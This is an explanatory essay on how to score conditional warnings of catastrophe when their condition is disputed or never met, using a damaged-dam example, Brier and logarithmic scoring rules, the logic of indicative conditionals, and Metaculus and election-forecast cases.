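# Scoring conditional warnings when the condition is disputed or never met

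## What a conditional warning claims, and what scoring it requires

A conditional warning is a claim of the form "if X happens, catastrophe C will follow". X is the *condition*, or antecedent, and C is the *outcome*, or consequent. Engineers, doctors and climate scientists make such claims, and some people who worry about artificial intelligence warn that building ever larger systems without adequate alignment (making the systems pursue what people intend) will lead to disaster. Some warnings include a probability.

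A conditional warning is harder to check than an ordinary forecast, such as a prediction of rain tomorrow, because its condition may never be met, or the warner and a critic may disagree about whether it was. People still want to know who was right, if only to decide how much to trust the warner next time. How far they can find out depends partly on what "if" commits a speaker to, which philosophers and logicians have not settled.

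### A dam, a warner and a critic

Suppose a dam has a damaged spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the wall. An engineer warns, "If the reservoir is filled before the spillway is adequately repaired, the dam will fail within a year." Asked for a number, the engineer puts the chance of failure under that condition at 40%, while a critic puts it at 5%. Both see a 20% chance that the operators will fill the reservoir before adequately repairing the spillway.

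The 40% and the 5% are *conditional probabilities*: the probability of the outcome on the supposition that the condition holds, written P(C|X). The definition is

P(C|X) = P(X and C) / P(X), provided that P(X) is not zero.

The warner gives 8% to "filled unrepaired and fails", 12% to "filled unrepaired and holds" and 80% to "not filled unrepaired". The warner's probability of failure if filled unrepaired is therefore 8/20, or 40%. The critic gives the same three outcomes 1%, 19% and 80%, so the critic's probability is 1/20, or 5%.

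The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001, substantially revised 2025) traces this way of judging conditionals to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1929 he described two people who argue over "If p, will q?" while both doubt p. Each adds p hypothetically to what they know and argues about q on that basis. The warner and the critic can likewise disagree about what recklessness would lead to without having a view on whether the operators will be reckless.

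This is also why a conditional probability usually stays put when only the chance of the condition moves. If the government refuses permission to fill the reservoir, P(X) might drop from 20% to 2%, but the warner has learned nothing new about the concrete and should still say 40%. (Nor is P(C|X) the same as the causal effect of filling the reservoir, meaning how much that act would change the chance of failure.)

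The number also matters because the warning, that the dam "will fail", is unqualified. The warner thinks "filled and holds" more likely than "filled and fails", by 12% to 8%, and so does not really believe the warning as worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a milder case, "If you buy the lottery ticket, you will lose", which is very probably right but which the speaker should still have qualified. Many real warnings are unqualified too, and a listener cannot tell whether the warner's probability is 40% or 95%. A scorer who takes such a warning literally is scoring a stronger claim than the warner holds.

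### The Brier score and proper scoring

The usual way to grade a probability is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the operators fill the reservoir without making repairs and the dam fails, the warner scores (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 and the critic scores (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025. If the dam holds instead, the warner scores 0.16 and the critic 0.0025.

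Squaring may look arbitrary, but it serves a purpose. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is p and announces q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects the best score by announcing what they believe. A warner who believes 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 40% and 0.49 for exaggerating to 90%. If the rule used the plain gap without squaring it, the same warner would expect a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 40% and only 0.40 for announcing 0%. A worried engineer would then expect a better score by declaring the dam safe.

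A scoring rule with this property is *proper*. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2023) defines a rule as proper if you cannot expect a better score by stating a value other than your real degree of belief, and as *strictly* proper if your real degree of belief is the only value with the best expected score. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies the idea beyond yes-or-no events, to forecasts of how long something will take to happen, and also treats the score as a penalty. Some authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward, which makes no substantive difference.

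All of this presupposes a 1 or a 0 to compare the forecast with.

### Four ways the story can end

For the dam there are four possible endings:

- The operators fill the reservoir unrepaired, and the dam fails within the year.
- They fill it unrepaired, and the dam holds.
- The condition never comes about, because they repair the spillway first or leave the reservoir low.
- They do some repairs and fill the reservoir, and the warner and the critic then dispute whether the repairs were adequate.

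Only the first two endings give an undisputed 1 or 0 against which to score the 40% and the 5%. Disputes aside, both parties put an 80% chance on the condition never being met, so they can tell from the start that their disagreement will probably go untested. The disputed ending is possible because of the word "adequately". Wording the condition as "before the concrete in bay four has been replaced" would leave less room for argument, but it might miss what the warner is worried about.

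Warners often hope that the condition in their warning will never be met. If the operators believe the warning, they repair the spillway, so the condition is false and the warning goes untested. Effective warnings are therefore harder to check for accuracy.

Forecasters call a closely related problem the self-defeating prophecy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates it with Covid-19. In the paper's stylised model, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of 90% then leads to few cases, and a forecast of 10% leads to many. In this "prophet's dilemma", the outcome goes against the forecast whatever probability the forecaster gives.

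A conditional forecast avoids this problem. In the same model, the forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and be correct whichever policy follows. The forecast influences which policy is chosen but not what happens under each policy. Similarly, the dam warning can change whether the operators fill the reservoir without changing the 40%.

This works only if the warning affects the outcome solely through the condition. Suppose the operators ignore the advice and fill the reservoir, but the warning makes them nervous enough to post a watch on the wall and open the gates at the first crack. The warning has then lowered the chance of failure even when the condition is met, so 40% may no longer be right, although it was right before the warning.

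A conditional forecast avoids the problem of having no right answer, but its right answer may be unobservable. Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a forecast can be correct. It is *observationally* correct if it is right about the conditions that can still occur once the forecast is issued, and *counterfactually* correct if it is right about the conditions that can no longer occur. A warning that operators are certain to heed can be correct only in the counterfactual sense, which observation cannot check.

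As the same authors point out, the standard theory of scoring rules usually assumes that the forecast does not influence the event, an assumption spelled out in the literature as early as 1956. But people issue warnings to influence events. Boeken and colleagues prove that when forecasts have such influence, ordinarily proper scoring rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts, even conditional ones. A warner scored by a proper rule may therefore not do best by being candid.

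### Three readings of "if X, then C"

What verdict should the warning itself get in each ending? That depends on what the sentence means, and there are three main candidates.

On the **material** reading, "if X, then C" is false only when X is true and C is false. Gottlob Frege built this conditional into modern logic in 1879, Bertrand Russell called it material implication, and logic textbooks still teach it. The warning is therefore true whenever its condition is false. If the operators never fill the reservoir, the engineer's warning was true, and so was any other claim about what would happen if they filled it, however absurd.

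There are real arguments for the material reading. If all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red, you can conclude that if the first isn't red, the second is. The material reading explains why, which its rivals have some trouble doing. Paul Grice argued in 1967 that the odd cases are true but misleading things to say. David Lewis gave an example that suits warnings well. Someone says of wholesome mushrooms, "You won't eat those and live", knowing that the listener will now leave them alone. The remark is true because the listener doesn't eat them. Grice's point is a good one about what it is proper to say, but it does not make the material reading a good account of belief, because a listener who is sure that nobody will eat the mushrooms can still reasonably reject "If you eat them, you will die".

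A more recent defence of the material reading comes from Timothy Williamson, who in 2020 imagined two competent engineers at a run-down nuclear plant, each able to see one warning light. When the detector works, both lights show red if the core is overheating and green if it is not. When it is broken, each light shows a colour at random. One engineer sees red and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is overheating." The other sees green and reports, "If the detector is working, the core is not overheating." Neither has made a mistake, but a controller who trusts both cannot accept both reports by supposing that the detector works and asking what follows. Read materially, the reports are consistent and together imply that the detector is broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants the case but calls it unusual. The case shows that competent people with different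 evidence can issue contradictory conditional warnings in good faith, which a scorer should keep in mind, but it does not show that people ordinarily pass on only the material claim. If a doctor tells you that you are unlikely to become seriously ill if you catch a virus, you don't conclude that you will probably catch it, as the material reading would require.

On the **conditional assertion** reading, someone who says "if X, then C" asserts C on condition that X. If X turns out false, the assertion lapses. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2019), in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, find the idea in the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, in Hans Reichenbach and in W. V. Quine. In 1936, de Finetti gave the conditional three values: true if X and C are both true, false if X is true and C false, and null if X is false. He modelled it on a bet. Someone who bets that the dam will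 fail if the operators fill the reservoir without repairing the spillway wins if they do and it fails, loses if they do and it holds, and gets the stake back if they don't. When X is false, what happens to C doesn't affect the bet, so the stake is returned even if the operators repair the spillway and an earthquake then brings the dam down.

The British philosopher of language Michael Dummett distinguished two senses of truth. In the narrow sense, a conditional with a false condition is neither true nor false. In the wider sense, a statement counts as true as long as it isn't false, so the same conditional is true. The material reading and de Finetti's differ largely in how they treat these void cases, and the material reading counts them all as true.

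There is some evidence that people judge conditionals in de Finetti's way. Égré and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which Baratgin, Over and Politzer asked participants to judge conditionals as "true", "false" or "neither", and varied whether each part was clearly true, clearly false or uncertain. The answers matched de Finetti's table better than the rival three-valued tables, and they tracked people's judgements about bets.

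The reading also has awkward consequences. If someone says "If you press that button there will be an explosion" and nobody presses it, the warning was neither true nor false, but a reader may feel that a warning which averted a disaster deserves more credit than "null". One reply is that the speaker still expressed a conditional belief, which gave a listener who trusted them a reason to leave the button alone. A void warning can still have been sincere, useful and well founded. Paired warnings cause more trouble. An engineer might say "If you fill it unrepaired it will fail, and if you repair it first it will hold." One half always has a false condition and is therefore void, and in de Finetti's table a conjunction is true only if both halves are true. The pair can therefore turn out false but never true, however good the engineering. The practical answer is to score the halves separately.

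On the **counterfactual** reading, the sentence is about what happens in a situation where X holds, whether or not that situation is actual. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that the conditional is true if C is true in the nearest possible world where X is true, meaning the one that otherwise differs least from ours. Lewis gave a related account in 1973, on which C must hold in all the nearest X-worlds, but he meant it only for sentences with "would" and treated plain "if… will" sentences as material conditionals. If the operators do fill the reservoir unrepaired, the nearest X-world is our own, and we can see whether the warning was true. If they don't, its truth depends on the state of the concrete and that year's rainfall in a world that nobody observes.

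The counterfactual reading is probably closest to what people have in mind when they argue afterwards about whether the warner was right. After the repairs, "it will fail if you fill it" naturally becomes "it would have failed if you had filled it". *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (Gilio, Over and colleagues, 2023) remarks that when a conditional is void, a counterfactual might be used in its place. But someone can accept one form and reject the other. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", and many of them reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

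Occasionally, later events indicate what would have happened if the condition had been met. Suppose one person tells another not to enter a building because they will get hurt, the other stays outside, and the roof collapses. "I told you so" seems fair, although the condition was never met. For the dam, the equivalent would be a contractor who opens the spillway for repair and finds a cavity under it.

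Relying on the nearest world can give implausible answers, however. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, you draw one of a hundred straws: ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? The sensible answer is 10%. If we go by the nearest world, a 10 cm straw that had been longer would have been the 11 cm one, so the answer is 91%. The dam has the same problem. If the crew repaired the spillway completely, the nearest world in which they didn't is one where they left a single joint unsealed, and that dam is much safer than the one the warner was talking about.

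The table gives the verdict on the flat warning under each reading.

| Ending | Material | Conditional assertion or bet | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition met, dam fails | True | True (bet won) | True |
| Condition met, dam holds | False | False (bet lost) | False |
| Condition not met | True | Void (stake returned) | True or false, unobserved |
| Condition disputed, dam fails | True whoever is right about the repairs | True or void, depending on the ruling | True if the condition was met, otherwise unobserved |
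| Condition disputed, dam holds | False or true, depending on the ruling | False or void, depending on the ruling | False if the condition was met, otherwise unobserved |

The three readings agree wherever the condition is clearly met, so the choice between them matters only when the condition is disputed or unmet. For disputed endings, the table assumes that there is a fact about whether the repairs were adequate and that somebody, the *resolver*, rules on it. If "adequately" is so vague that there is no such fact, the logicians disagree again. De Finetti makes the conditional null whenever its condition is indeterminate. William Cooper and John Cantwell independently treat an indeterminate condition as though it were met, so the warning is true if the dam fails and false if it holds. A 1979 table by Farrell makes the warning false if the dam holds and indeterminate if it fails. These logicians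 were not writing about disputes, but a resolver who cannot decide has much the same options.

### Why the material reading cannot be the basis for a score

The material reading has an obvious attraction for a scorer, because it always returns a verdict once the facts are in. It turns the warning into an ordinary event, "either the reservoir is not filled unrepaired, or the dam fails", whose probability is

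P(not X) + P(X) × P(C|X).

This is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.88 for the warner and 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81 for the critic. So the critic must call the warning 81% likely to be true despite thinking it badly exaggerated. The disagreement shrinks from 35 percentage points to 7 because both totals include the same 0.80, and the disagreement affects only the remaining 0.20.

The shrinkage gets worse as the condition becomes less likely. If both put the chance of filling at 5%, the figures are 97% and about 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same point with a road trip. The travellers put the chance that the road will be impassable if it snows at 20%, and the chance of snow at 50%, so the material conditional has a probability of 60%. When the forecast for snow drops to 25%, that probability rises to 80%, although nobody has learned anything about the road. By the same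 logic, every precaution the dam's operators take would make the warning more likely to be true.

The opposite claim, "If the reservoir is filled unrepaired, the dam will hold," also gets a high probability on this measure, at 92% on the warner's numbers and 99% on the critic's. Since the warner finds both the warning and its opposite highly probable, the measure doesn't capture what the two disagree about.

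Brier scores on these figures wrongly favour alarm. If the reservoir is never filled, the material claim counts as true, so the warner scores (1 − 0.88)² = 0.0144 and the critic scores (1 − 0.81)² = 0.0361. Lower is better, so the warner is ahead, although there is no new evidence about the dam. A third engineer who insists that failure is certain puts the material claim at 100% and gets a perfect score of 0. That engineer would score badly if the operators filled the reservoir and the dam held, but everyone agrees that the reservoir will probably never be filled, and whenever it isn't, the most extreme warner gets the best score.

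Another option is to score the joint event "filled unrepaired and the dam fails". The warner gives that 8% and the critic 1%, again a gap of 7 points. Any untested warning, including one that was heeded, now counts as a miss for the warner, whereas the earlier rule counted it as a success.

Lewis proved in 1976 that, in general, no event has a probability that always equals a person's P(C|X), which here would be 40% for the warner and 5% for the critic. The dam example shows the gist of an argument for this. Suppose there were such an event, W. If W is true in every case where the material claim is true, then W is true whenever the reservoir isn't filled unrepaired, so the warner must give it at least 80%, not 40%. Otherwise, W can be false even in cases where "filled and holds" does not occur. Now take an inspector who has established that the dam cannot hold if the operators fill it unrepaired,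 but who doesn't know whether they will. Her P(C|X) is 100%, but W may still be false as far as she knows, so her probability for W need not be 100%.

What the 40% can be is a price. Let a ticket pay €1 if the operators fill the reservoir unrepaired and the dam fails, nothing if they fill it and the dam holds, and the purchase price back if the condition is never met. Gilio and colleagues derive the fair price v by setting the expected gain to zero:

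P(X and C)(1 − v) + P(X and not C)(0 − v) + P(not X)(v − v) = 0.

The last term vanishes, and the rest gives v = P(X and C) / P(X), which is P(C|X). The warner should pay up to 40 cents for the ticket and the critic up to 5 cents, whether the chance of filling is 2% or 90%. These prices reflect their full disagreement because the refund cancels the bet if X doesn't happen. On the numbers both accept, they should expect a refund four times out of five.

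## Scoring only when the condition is met

The refundable ticket has a counterpart in scoring: if the condition is never met, the scorer charges the forecaster no penalty. The rule is

loss = I(X) × (I(C) − p)²,

where p is the forecast of C given X, I(X) is 1 if X happens and 0 if it does not, and I(C) does the same for C. When X happens, the loss is the ordinary Brier score. When X does not happen, the loss is zero whatever p was, and the forecast is void.

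Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane credit the rule to de Finetti in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. He had first defined probabilities as fair betting prices, but he worried that people would adjust a price to what they guessed their opponent believed, because the opponent chooses which side of the bet to take. A penalty avoids this problem because it involves no opponent. Gilio and Sanfilippo credit de Finetti only with the penalty for unconditional events and attribute the conditional version to later work in *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013).

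### Why the rule is proper, and when it stops working

Suppose a forecaster believes that C has probability r given X. With probability P(X) × r the loss will be (1 − p)², with probability P(X) × (1 − r) it will be p², and otherwise it will be zero. The expected loss is therefore

P(X) × [r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p²] = P(X) × [r(1 − r) + (p − r)²].

The bracket is the expected Brier score from the previous section, with r as the forecaster's belief. As long as P(X) is above zero, the expected loss is smallest only when p equals r, so the rule is strictly proper. The forecaster doesn't have to state P(X) or agree with anyone on it, because P(X) multiplies the expected loss of every answer by the same amount. The warner, who puts the chance of filling at 20%, expects a loss of 0.048 for announcing their actual belief of 40% and 0.098 for exaggerating to 90%.

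The rule can use penalties other than the squared one. Schervish and colleagues define it for any pair of penalties, one for when C happens and one for when it doesn't, and apply either one only if X happens. The underlying result is that, given that the condition holds, only the forecast conditional on it has the best expected score under a strictly proper rule. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes this result as trivial.

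If P(X) is zero, the expected loss is zero for every p. A forecaster who is certain that the operators will repair the spillway first therefore expects the same score from 40% as from 0% or 100%. In one of their proofs, Schervish and colleagues call the conditional forecast "arbitrary" in this case. They also give an example in which someone assigns 90% to one event and 70% to another, both conditional on B, although the two events cannot both happen. An engineer would do the same by saying that the dam, if filled unrepaired, has a 90% chance of failing within the year and a 70% chance of holding. By the usual betting test these forecasts are still *coherent*, meaning that nobody can devise a set of bets on which the engineer is sure to lose. If the operators never fill the reservoir, the bets are cancelled and the engineer loses nothing.

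Gilio and Sanfilippo use a stricter test, which considers only the cases where at least one of the conditions is met. The engineer's two numbers fail it, because anyone who bought both bets would pay 1.60 and collect 1.00 if the operators filled the reservoir. The stricter test seems better for judging warnings, because a warner shouldn't be able to excuse contradictory numbers by pointing out that the condition will never be met.

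Schervish and colleagues also prove that, under continuous and strictly proper rules that satisfy some mild assumptions, any finite set of incoherent forecasts scores worse than some coherent set in every possible outcome. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that the operators fill the reservoir without repairing the dam at 20%, the chance that the dam fails in that case at 40%, and the chance of both at 20%, when the first two forecasts imply 8%. The three Brier scores add up to 1.64 if the operators fill the reservoir and the dam fails, 0.84 if they fill it and the dam holds, and 0.08 if they don't fill it. The coherent forecasts 24%, 48% and 11.52% give lower totals of about 1.63, 0.82 and 0.07. A scorer can therefore fault the engineer's numbers even if the operators never fill the reservoir. But the original warner's and critic's numbers are all coherent, so a scorer cannot use this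 test to choose between them.

### How much a tested warning reveals

On the Brier scores worked out earlier, the critic comes out ahead by 0.1575 if the operators fill the reservoir unrepaired and the dam holds (0.0025 against 0.16), and the warner by 0.5425 if it fails (0.36 against 0.9025). If the true risk is r, the warner's expected lead is

0.5425r − 0.1575(1 − r) = 0.7r − 0.1575,

which is zero when r is 22.5%. That is the midpoint between 40% and 5%, because the expected Brier score rises with the squared distance between forecast and truth, so the nearer forecaster wins.

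A single test gives little evidence of whether the warner or the critic is nearer the truth. Even if the true risk is 40%, as the warner said, the dam will hold six times out of ten, and each time the critic will get the better score. Twenty independent tests of warnings like this one would usually be enough to tell. The warner is ahead if at least five dams fail, which happens about 95% of the time if the true risk is 40% and less than 1% of the time if it is 5%.

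If each condition has only a 20% chance of being met, the pair would have to disagree about roughly 100 dams to get 20 tests. If the warner is right, the expected lead is 0.1225 per tested warning but 0.0245, a fifth as much, per warning issued. If each condition had a 2% chance, getting 20 tests would take about 1,000 warnings. Few people who warn of catastrophes make anywhere near that many comparable claims.

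Zero is the best possible Brier score, so a void forecast entered as a zero looks perfect and improves the forecaster's average. If a forecaster issues 100 warnings, the conditions of only five are met, and each of those five scores 0.36, the average loss is 0.018 over all 100 warnings and 0.36 over the five that count. The 0.018 average can't be used to compare this forecaster with one who warned about likelier conditions, because the void forecasts lower it. The safest comparison is between two people who forecast the same questions, as the warner and the critic did.

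### Warners who can prevent the test

The proof above treats P(X) as fixed, which is often wrong for a warning, since its purpose is to stop the operators. Boeken and colleagues' result that ordinarily proper rules can fail when the forecast influences events also applies to the void rule. For example, suppose that the warner believes 40%, and that the operators would go ahead with probability 20% if they heard that number but only 5% if they heard 90%. The warner expects to lose 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 by being candid and 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245 by exaggerating. Exaggerating increases the expected loss if the operators go ahead, but it makes them so much less likely to do so that the overall expected loss falls by about half.

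Turning the penalty into a reward reverses the incentive. If a scorer awards 1 minus the loss for each tested forecast and nothing for a void one, the candid warner's expected reward is 0.20 × 0.76 = 0.152. If announcing 10% would reassure the operators enough to raise the chance of filling to 60%, the expected reward would rise to 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.402. The two versions of the score are equivalent for a forecaster who can't influence whether the condition is met, but a warner who can does best by overstating the risk under the penalty and understating it under the reward.

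Boeken and colleagues discuss a possible remedy from Chen and others (2011), *inverse probability weighting*, in which the scorer divides the loss by the probability that the condition would be met after the forecast. In the penalty example, the candid 40% then has an expected loss of 0.24 and the exaggerated 90% has 0.49, so the candid forecast again scores better. However, the scorer has to know that probability, and it must not be zero. An organiser could satisfy both requirements by choosing the action by a lottery with known odds, but nobody would decide whether to fill a damaged reservoir that way.

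### Scoring a joint forecast

Another approach is to ask each forecaster for the probability of every ending and always give a score. The warner's figures were 8% for "filled unrepaired and fails", 12% for "filled unrepaired and holds" and 80% for "not filled unrepaired". The critic's were 1%, 19% and 80%. The *logarithmic rule* charges a forecaster minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the ending that occurred. Because P(X and C) equals P(X) × P(C|X), the penalty splits into two parts:

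−ln P(X and C) = −ln P(X) − ln P(C|X).

The first part scores the forecast of the condition, and the second scores the forecast of the outcome given the condition.

| Ending | Part for the condition (both) | Part for the outcome, warner | Part for the outcome, critic | Total, warner | Total, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled unrepaired, dam fails | 1.61 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 2.53 | 4.61 |
| Filled unrepaired, dam holds | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 1.66 |
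| Not filled unrepaired | 0.22 | none | none | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The score in the last row measures only how well each person predicted what the operators would do. Suppose a third engineer is certain that the dam would fail if the reservoir were filled, and gives a 10% chance that the operators will fill it. If they leave it low, that engineer's penalty is 0.11, lower than either of the other engineers' penalties. An engineer who is certain that the dam would hold, and who also gives filling a 10% chance, gets the same penalty. The joint score may be useful if the warner also made claims about how reckless the operators were, but it doesn't help settle whether the concrete was sound.

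*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster gets the same logarithmic score for predicting A and then B as for predicting both jointly, which is the splitting property. In *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2025) make this property a requirement, which they call aggregation coherence. The score for a detailed forecast must equal the score for the coarse part (was the reservoir filled?) plus the score for the detail within it (did the dam fail?). They show that the logarithmic rule is the only one, apart from changes of scale and starting point, that satisfies aggregation coherence, strict propriety and *locality*. Locality means that the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

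The Brier score can be misleading unless forecasts are scored only when the condition is met. With three possible endings, the usual Brier score is the sum of the squared errors on all three, and lower is better. If the operators leave the reservoir low, the warner scores 0.08² + 0.12² + 0.20² = 0.0608 and the critic scores 0.01² + 0.19² + 0.20² = 0.0762. The warner is ahead, although both gave 80% to what happened and nobody has learned anything about the dam. The critic does worse only because the warner split the remaining 20% more evenly between the other two endings. An engineer who gave each of them 10% would have done better still.

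A scorer who prefers squared errors can avoid this by scoring the two parts separately. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that adding proper scores for a set of marginal and conditional forecasts gives a proper score for the whole set. A scorer could therefore add an ordinary Brier score for the condition to the void rule's score for the outcome. With the reservoir low, both engineers would get 0.04 for the condition and nothing for the dam.

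The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic rule affects who scores better when the condition is met. The warner and the critic break even at a true risk of about 18% under the logarithmic rule and 22.5% under the Brier score. At a true risk of 20%, the critic would therefore have the better expected Brier score and the warner the better expected logarithmic score. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns "the dam will fail" a probability of 100% if the dam holds.

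### Conditional questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online platform where members forecast public events and build up a record of scores, introduced *conditional pairs* in February 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). Each pair joins two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community put the probability of this fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. If Bing failed to reach 5% and Alphabet's value fell below $1 trillion, Metaculus would score only the 44%, like any other forecast on a question that resolved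 Yes. Metaculus later allowed numbers and dates as outcomes, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

As Metaculus pointed out at the launch, two forecasters can agree about Bing and about Alphabet and still have very different views of how the two are related. Conditional pairs make that disagreement visible, which a dispute over a conditional warning needs, but they don't guarantee that it will be tested. If the dam were a conditional pair and the operators repaired the spillway, Metaculus would score only the forecasts of failure for a repaired dam, which the warner and the critic would probably both have put close to zero. Another of the first pairs was about whether Democrats would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt by 2024. There was no default, so the forecasts that assumed one went unscored.

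Metaculus closes some questions without a score, labeling them either *ambiguous* or *annulled*. A question is ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, or when one of its assumptions turns out to be false. This includes the branch of a conditional pair whose condition isn't met. The dam question would be annulled if everyone agreed that the reservoir stayed low, and ambiguous if nobody could find out what the repair crew did. If everyone knew what the crew did but the question had never defined "adequately", it would probably be annulled, though that is up to whoever rules on the condition.

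Neither "annulled" nor "ambiguous" affects anyone's score, so the distinction matters mainly to people who read the record later and would want to know whether a warning went unscored because its condition wasn't met or because nobody could tell. Until April 2023, Metaculus used "ambiguous" for both cases. It also advises against questions that have no clear way to resolve No, so that the only realistic results are Yes and annulled. A warning has the same problem if the warner can always find some reason why the condition wasn't quite met after the dam has held.

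Metaculus ran a tournament of conditional questions, the *Conditional Cup*, from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. It planned to add one question a week, about 60 over 14 months, with forecasters predicting both branches of each. The cup's page later listed 50. Metaculus does not appear to have published an analysis of the results or a count of the annulled branches. Under its rules, Metaculus annuls exactly one branch of every pair whose parent resolves Yes or No, so if all 50 parents resolved that way, it annulled 50 of the 100 branches. By comparison, in one contest with ordinary questions, Metaculus annulled 4 of the 100 it had put to professional forecasters.

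Warnings usually take the "if Yes" form, so the number of void "if Yes" branches is more relevant to them. Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve No. If the cup's parent questions resolved No at the same rate, about 35 of the 50 "if Yes" branches went unscored. This is only a rough guess, because the organisers may have picked parent questions with more even odds.

### What the 2020 election tournament found

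In early 2020, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, commissioned conditional forecasts from the forecasting company Hypermind. Forecasters predicted five US indicators for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, both if Donald Trump won the 2020 election and if he didn't. The indicators were total Covid deaths, GDP, the S&P 500, the employment rate among people of prime working age and the country's rank in the World Happiness Report. Hypermind collected the forecasts between August and November 2020. An Open Philanthropy staff member reviewed the 2022 results in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*.

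Trump lost, so the forecasts to score were those for a world in which he didn't win. Two of the five, for the S&P 500 and GDP, beat chance, meaning that they got a better logarithmic score than a forecast that spread the probability evenly over all permitted answers. The forecast for employment was about four percentage points too low. Forecasters expected between 100,000 and 300,000 Covid deaths, but there were about 750,000 by the review's figures. Their combined forecast gave the true number no probability, so its logarithmic score was infinitely bad.

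The forecasts for the two conditions mostly differed by small amounts. Forecasters expected the United States to rank 19.9th for happiness on average if Trump won and 18.4th if he didn't, and the actual rank was 15th. The error was about twice the difference between the two forecasts, and for Covid deaths it was about 13 times the difference. The review concludes that when a method's typical error exceeds the difference it predicts, the difference is more likely to be noise.

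That is a reasonable warning, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. Forecasters who failed to foresee new variants of the virus would probably have failed to foresee them under either president. An error that affects both forecasts equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference could be accurate even if both forecasts are far off. Nobody can check this, because the election voided one branch of every question. The void rule therefore can't score a forecast of the difference a condition makes, only a forecast of what happens if the condition is met.

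Five indicators is also a small number, and the reviewer suspects they were badly chosen for the purpose, since economic growth may not depend much on which party holds the presidency. Other conditional questions have produced wider gaps. In a Metaculus example cited in the review, forecasters gave a 37% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if high-level machine intelligence arrived by 2040, and 22% if it didn't.

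### How the record of tested warnings can mislead

Authorities don't ignore warnings at random, so the cases in which they went ahead can be a misleading test of the warners. If 35 authorities ignored warnings and only a handful suffered disasters, the warners could look like alarmists even if their warnings were generally sound.

Suppose there are 100 warnings. Fifty are sound, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if the condition is met, and the other 50 are unsound, with a 5% chance. The authorities are fairly good at telling them apart, and allow the condition to be met in 10% of the sound cases and 60% of the unsound ones.

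| | Sound warnings | Unsound warnings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number issued | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Risk if the condition comes about | 80% | 5% | 42.5% |
| Condition comes about | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Expected catastrophes | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Catastrophes per tested warning | 80% | 5% | about 16% |

The observed failure rate is about 16%, although the average risk over all 100 warnings is 42.5%. Suppose an alarmist announces 80% every time and a sceptic announces 5% every time. If the authorities had allowed the condition in all 100 cases, the two would tie exactly, each with an expected average Brier score of 0.385. On the 35 tested warnings, the alarmist's expected score is 0.546 and the sceptic's is 0.144. The sceptic leads only because the authorities judged well and prevented most of the catastrophes that the sceptic would have got wrong.

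The bias can also exaggerate the danger if operators ignore sound warnings more often than unsound ones. This could happen if operators who skip repairs also skip other maintenance. If the authorities allowed the condition in 60% of the sound cases and 10% of the unsound ones, about 69% of the tested warnings would end in catastrophe.

The void rule is still proper. For a forecaster who cannot tell a sound warning from an unsound one, the probability of catastrophe given that the authorities let the condition happen is about 16%, because their decision is evidence that the case was safe. Announcing 16% each time gives an expected score of 0.132 on the tested warnings, while announcing 42.5% gives a worse one, 0.204. But a listener who wants to know what would happen if the authorities stopped heeding warnings needs the 42.5%, and the rule penalises the forecaster who gives it.

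The difficulty largely disappears for a forecaster who can tell sound warnings from unsound ones. Announcing 80% for the sound warnings and 5% for the unsound ones earns an expected score of 0.064 on the tested cases, far better than the alarmist's or the sceptic's. This assumes that the authorities know nothing about each case that the forecaster doesn't. If they do, they will tend to allow the safer cases even among the warnings that the forecaster rates at 80%. It therefore helps to group a warner's tested claims by their stated probability before comparing them with events, but unfortunately many warnings come without one.

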